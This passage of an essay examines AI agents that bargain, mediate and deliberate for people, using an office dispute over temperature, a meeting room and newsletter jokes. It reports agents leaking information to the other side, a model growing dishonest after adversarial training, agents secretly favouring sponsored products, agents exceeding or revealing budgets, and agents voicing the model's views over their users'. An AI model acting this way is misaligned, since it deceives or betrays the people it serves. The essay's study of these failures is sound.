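The rules also introduced a new mistake, with an agent taking its own user for the other party. In a separate set of 12 cases, an agent with the rules made this mistake nine times without the label and three times with it. Labels had helped little when Yang and colleagues tested whether an assistant could keep secrets among several users, but they may help more when the agent has one person to serve and one to resist.

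Li and Shi also trained small models to be loyal. After early gains, further training mostly reduced leaks by increasing refusals, or the reverse. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit, which is a bold conclusion to draw from a few training methods and models with 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3.1 made fewer errors overall than Claude Sonnet, so some models evidently manage the trade-off better than others. But Li and Shi point to a similar trade-off at a much larger scale. Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. It left that training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

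The other party in every test was a language model, and a person might be more persuasive. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills by phone, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

An agent can also be disloyal without anyone pressuring it. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that a shopper cannot see whether an agent found the best offer, or whether it has an incentive to promote sponsored products. Li and Shi's benchmark would not detect this kind of disloyalty, because it tests loyalty against the other party to a conversation, not against the company that supplies the agent.

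### The case for letting agents bargain

If Ana's and Chloe's agents can be loyal and still talk to each other, they might settle the temperature by making a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can resolve such conflicts privately when bargaining is cheap and easy. For example, a factory could pay its neighbours to put up with some smoke if being able to emit it is worth more to the factory than clean air is to them. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make bargaining cheap and easy enough for this to become normal. He expects agents to begin with small matters, including the office thermostat.

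In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma. Their agent tells approaching delivery trucks how much the family would want for putting up with diesel fumes, and each truck's agent either pays or takes another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the way.

The argument needs six premises:

1. Many conflicts persist because finding the other people, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs more than the deal is worth.
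2. AI agents can do all of this at very little cost.
3. Each agent knows what its user wants and stays loyal.
4. Everyone knows who holds which rights at the start, and somebody enforces the deals.
5. Nobody blocks a deal by holding out for an absurd price.
6. What people are willing to pay is an acceptable way to decide whose wishes prevail.

If all six are true, the agents will find deals that everyone involved prefers to the starting point, and no central authority has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

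The claims about cost have wide support. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically, but warn of congestion and of prices that are harder to compare, and leave open whether people will be better off overall.

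According to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, Krier's essay partly inspired the village trial. The trial showed that agents could negotiate quickly, but people's attention was still limited. The software identified 9,688 possible introductions, and agents negotiated over whether to suggest them. For introductions that people accepted, the median negotiation took 4.9 seconds, while the median time from finding a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours. Only 147 introductions went ahead. Some residents already had too many promising invitations to manage.

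One reader of Krier's essay objected that it is sometimes useful for things to take effort. Now that AI can tailor a résumé to any job in seconds, applicants can flood employers with applications, and applying no longer shows that someone really wants the job.

Making bargaining easier also doesn't help when no deal is acceptable to both sides. Suppose Ana would need £50 to put up with jokes about religion in the company newsletter, and Ben would pay only £2 to include them. Their agents will quickly find that they have nothing to trade, so whether the newsletter contains the jokes depends entirely on who had the right to decide in the first place.

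### Who starts with the right

Starting rights matter even when a deal is possible. Ana, Ben and Chloe still want 18, 20 and 25 degrees. Suppose each degree away from their ideal costs Ana and Ben the equivalent of £1 a day each, and Chloe, who has a medical condition, £5.

If the office stays at 20 degrees unless everyone agrees to change it, Chloe's agent can offer Ana and Ben a little over £1 each for every extra degree. Chloe will buy all five degrees, because they are worth £25 a day to her and cost at least £10. If she starts with a right to 25 degrees, Ana and Ben would together pay at most £2 to lower the temperature by a degree, and she would want at least £5. The room ends up at 25 degrees either way, as Coase's theorem predicts, but in the first case Chloe pays at least £10 a day because she has a medical condition.

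If Chloe can afford only £4 a day, even the temperature depends on the starting rights. She can buy at most two degrees, so the room stays at 22 or below unless she had the right to 25 from the beginning. Krier accepts this and calls the choice of starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with existing law and change it through democratic politics, and he relies on courts to enforce the deals. The most important decision about Chloe's comfort is therefore a collective one, made before the agents negotiate.

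Holdouts are another difficulty, because the deal needs both Ana and Ben to agree. Each would lose only £5 a day at 25 degrees, but each can see that Chloe could pay more. If both demand £15, the total of £30 is more than the £25 the change is worth to her, and the deal fails.

Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Its members privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members do best by being honest, since everyone receives the same price and asking for more only risks losing the deal. But if nobody can receive less than they asked for, the common price must be at least as high as the highest request. Ana can enter £12 instead of £5. She and Ben then get £12 each, and Chloe still accepts the £24 total. Ana gains by exaggerating unless she overestimates how much Chloe will spend.

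Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, so that overstating it soon becomes expensive. The tax would discourage Ana from bluffing, but it would also charge people who truthfully report a serious need.

### Unequal agents

Even with fair starting rights, the result can depend on whose agent bargains better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

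Zhu and colleagues used sales between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as their baseline. Replacing the seller's model with a weaker one lowered the average price by 7 to 14 per cent, and replacing the buyer's raised it by 1 to 2 per cent. Profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than prices when the seller's model was weaker, because sellers still had to pay for the goods. These averages cover only 39 deals that every pair of models completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so houses affect the averages much more than phones do. Within one family of models, the larger ones also got better deals.

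Weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the list price.

All nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to agents on sale now. The gaps would matter less if everyone had equally good agents. Krier expects the technology to become cheap, as phones have, and suggests that governments could give people vouchers for an agent. An employer can easily give all its staff the same model, but Zhu and colleagues worry about consumer markets where shoppers with small models on their phones face merchants with large ones in the cloud.

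Besides haggling over a product, agents in a market have to find sellers, and a customer whose agent never finds the best one loses money before any haggling begins. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, lets agents for customers and businesses find one another, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure how well customers do overall and how easily someone can manipulate their agents.

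Users with more money and computing power can have an advantage even when a scarce good has no price. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which the agents of well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointment slots. They suggest that the platform could respond with caps or priority queues, which would again leave a central authority to decide how to share the slots.

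Krier would use prices for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and give each person an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. This answers much of the objection about wealth, but it gives up much of the original promise. Somebody has to decide which issues to settle by price, and votes on the rest can produce cycles like the one over late shifts.

### Mediators that look for agreement

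A mediator, unlike a bargaining agent, does not try to get the best terms for one side. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts a statement of what they have in common. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it in response. Participants in a large British study rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators, according to *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026).

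That is good evidence that a model can write a statement people like, but weaker evidence that they would accept a decision based on it, especially one that left them worse off. Low and colleagues' main criticism is that the machine saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. A single statement can also hide how divided the group is. In Pol.is, an older system, people vote on one another's statements, and the system maps the clusters of opinion without trying to produce a consensus.

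Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which produces several statements instead of one and guarantees that together they represent people's opinions proportionally. Suppose 100 employees write down what they think about religious jokes in the newsletter. Sixty oppose them, 20 want to allow them, and 20 want each team to decide. A mediator looking for one statement might write that humour should respect everybody. All 100 can accept that, but it doesn't settle whether to allow the jokes. A proportional list of five statements would have three for the 60 opponents and one for each smaller group. Managers who read it would learn what their staff think but would still have to choose a rule.

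### Sending an agent to the discussion

Low and colleagues tried to save the participants' time as well. Their public website, Habermolt, gives each user an agent that interviews them, remembers their views and joins discussions for them. The agents propose statements and rank them all. The site then combines these rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method to pick a winner. If one statement beats every other in a two-way vote, it wins. Otherwise, the rule gives priority to the stronger majorities. When Low and colleagues wrote, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

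The agents' opinions were more alike than they should have been. On a scale where 1 means two texts are practically the same, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 when the agent had just interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views influenced the opinions. Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users interviewed may have differed from the rest, but the result suggests that a personal agent may not represent its user's own views well.

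Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten discussions. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the users better than a plain summary did, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it.

| | Beats the plain summary: GPT judge | Beats the plain summary: Claude judge | Ease of acting on it: GPT judge | Ease of acting on it: Claude judge |
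|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank the statements | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes it, with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both fully representative and fully practical, since naming a deadline or a person responsible gives somebody a reason to object. That is plausible, but the size of the trade-off depends on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific statement as representing people badly, while the Claude judge rated it almost as representative as the agents' winner and much more useful. Only the users could settle which judge was right, and the test did not ask them.

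Users seldom corrected their agents either. Of 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one, although the site emailed users each week about something their agent had done. Low and Duys argue in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that an agent its user never corrects stops representing that person and starts to reflect the company that built the model. They add that people could cheat by sending several agents or making their agent's position more extreme, and that knowing what someone would prefer does not give an agent permission to decide for them.

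The village went further and used agents to allocate $10,000 from a community fund. Residents created 82 AI personas, which evaluated the proposals, and a program combined their evaluations. The residents had helped write the personas' values but did not confirm the final allocation. One said their persona had voted "pretty much how I would have", and another had to correct a vote. The items at stake included 3D-printer filament and a bucket hat, so the lack of confirmation probably did little harm. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that people would need clear ways to approve and withdraw such decisions if more depended on them.

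Low and Duys raise another problem that would remain even if every agent were perfectly accurate. People refine their views by arguing with one another, and they may lose the habit of arguing if agents do it for them. For example, an agent that accurately recorded Chloe's first ranking of the late-shift rules would preserve the cycle that a talk with Ben could end.

### Three disputes in one office

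Ana, Ben and Chloe still disagree about the temperature and about jokes on religion, and all three now want the only meeting room at ten on Monday.

| | Shared assistant | Personal agents | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | applies one rule, such as the median | compete for the thermostat, or bargain | asks why each person wants it, then looks for other options |
| Meeting room | compares needs, keeps a rota or draws lots | race to book, or bid | asks who could move |
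| Religious jokes | applies one policy to everyone | follow separate settings in private, with no common rule for the newsletter | drafts a rule that all three might accept |

A shared assistant that takes the median sets the heating to 20 degrees, however much this hurts Chloe. It can do better if the company tells it to put medical needs first, but then it has to know who has them. Personal agents that can each change the thermostat will keep undoing one another's settings. If they bargain instead, they can reach 25 degrees, but Chloe pays for it unless she starts with a right to the warmth. A mediator could learn about her condition in confidence and suggest that she take the desk beside the radiator. If Ana or Ben refuses to swap desks, the temperature stays where it was, so the mediator needs a fallback rule. For this dispute, the company should first decide that health comes before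 comfort, and a mediator can then help find the least unpleasant way to apply that decision.

The meeting room is a rival interest, and bargaining suits it better. If booking is free, personal agents have a reason to reserve the room for every hour their users might need, and colleagues will find it reserved but empty. Suppose the company instead gives each agent ten tokens a week to bid with. If the Monday slot is worth three tokens to Ana, four to Ben and eight to Chloe, Chloe gets it for a little over four. Because everyone gets the same number of tokens, Ana's higher salary gives her no advantage, and nobody can exaggerate their need on Monday without risking tokens they may want on Thursday. A shared assistant that just asks each person how much they need the room has no such protection against exaggeration. But a mediator should probably try first, since Ana may be just as happy with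 the room at eleven, and then she and Chloe needn't compete.

The jokes raise two disputes, one about what people read in private and one about the newsletter. Separate settings can deal with the first, but the newsletter needs one policy. If Ben's agent writes his article and Ana's writes hers, his joke goes in and nobody has considered her objection. A shared assistant could put the question to a vote, and Ana might lose by two to one. A mediator might propose that nothing under the company's name should joke about religion, while everyone remains free to do so in private drafts. Ben may accept that, but Ana won't if she thinks the company's AI should never write such jokes for anyone. The employer will then have to overrule one of them. The customers who receive the newsletter have no say under any of these arrangements unless the company asks them or makes them principals too.
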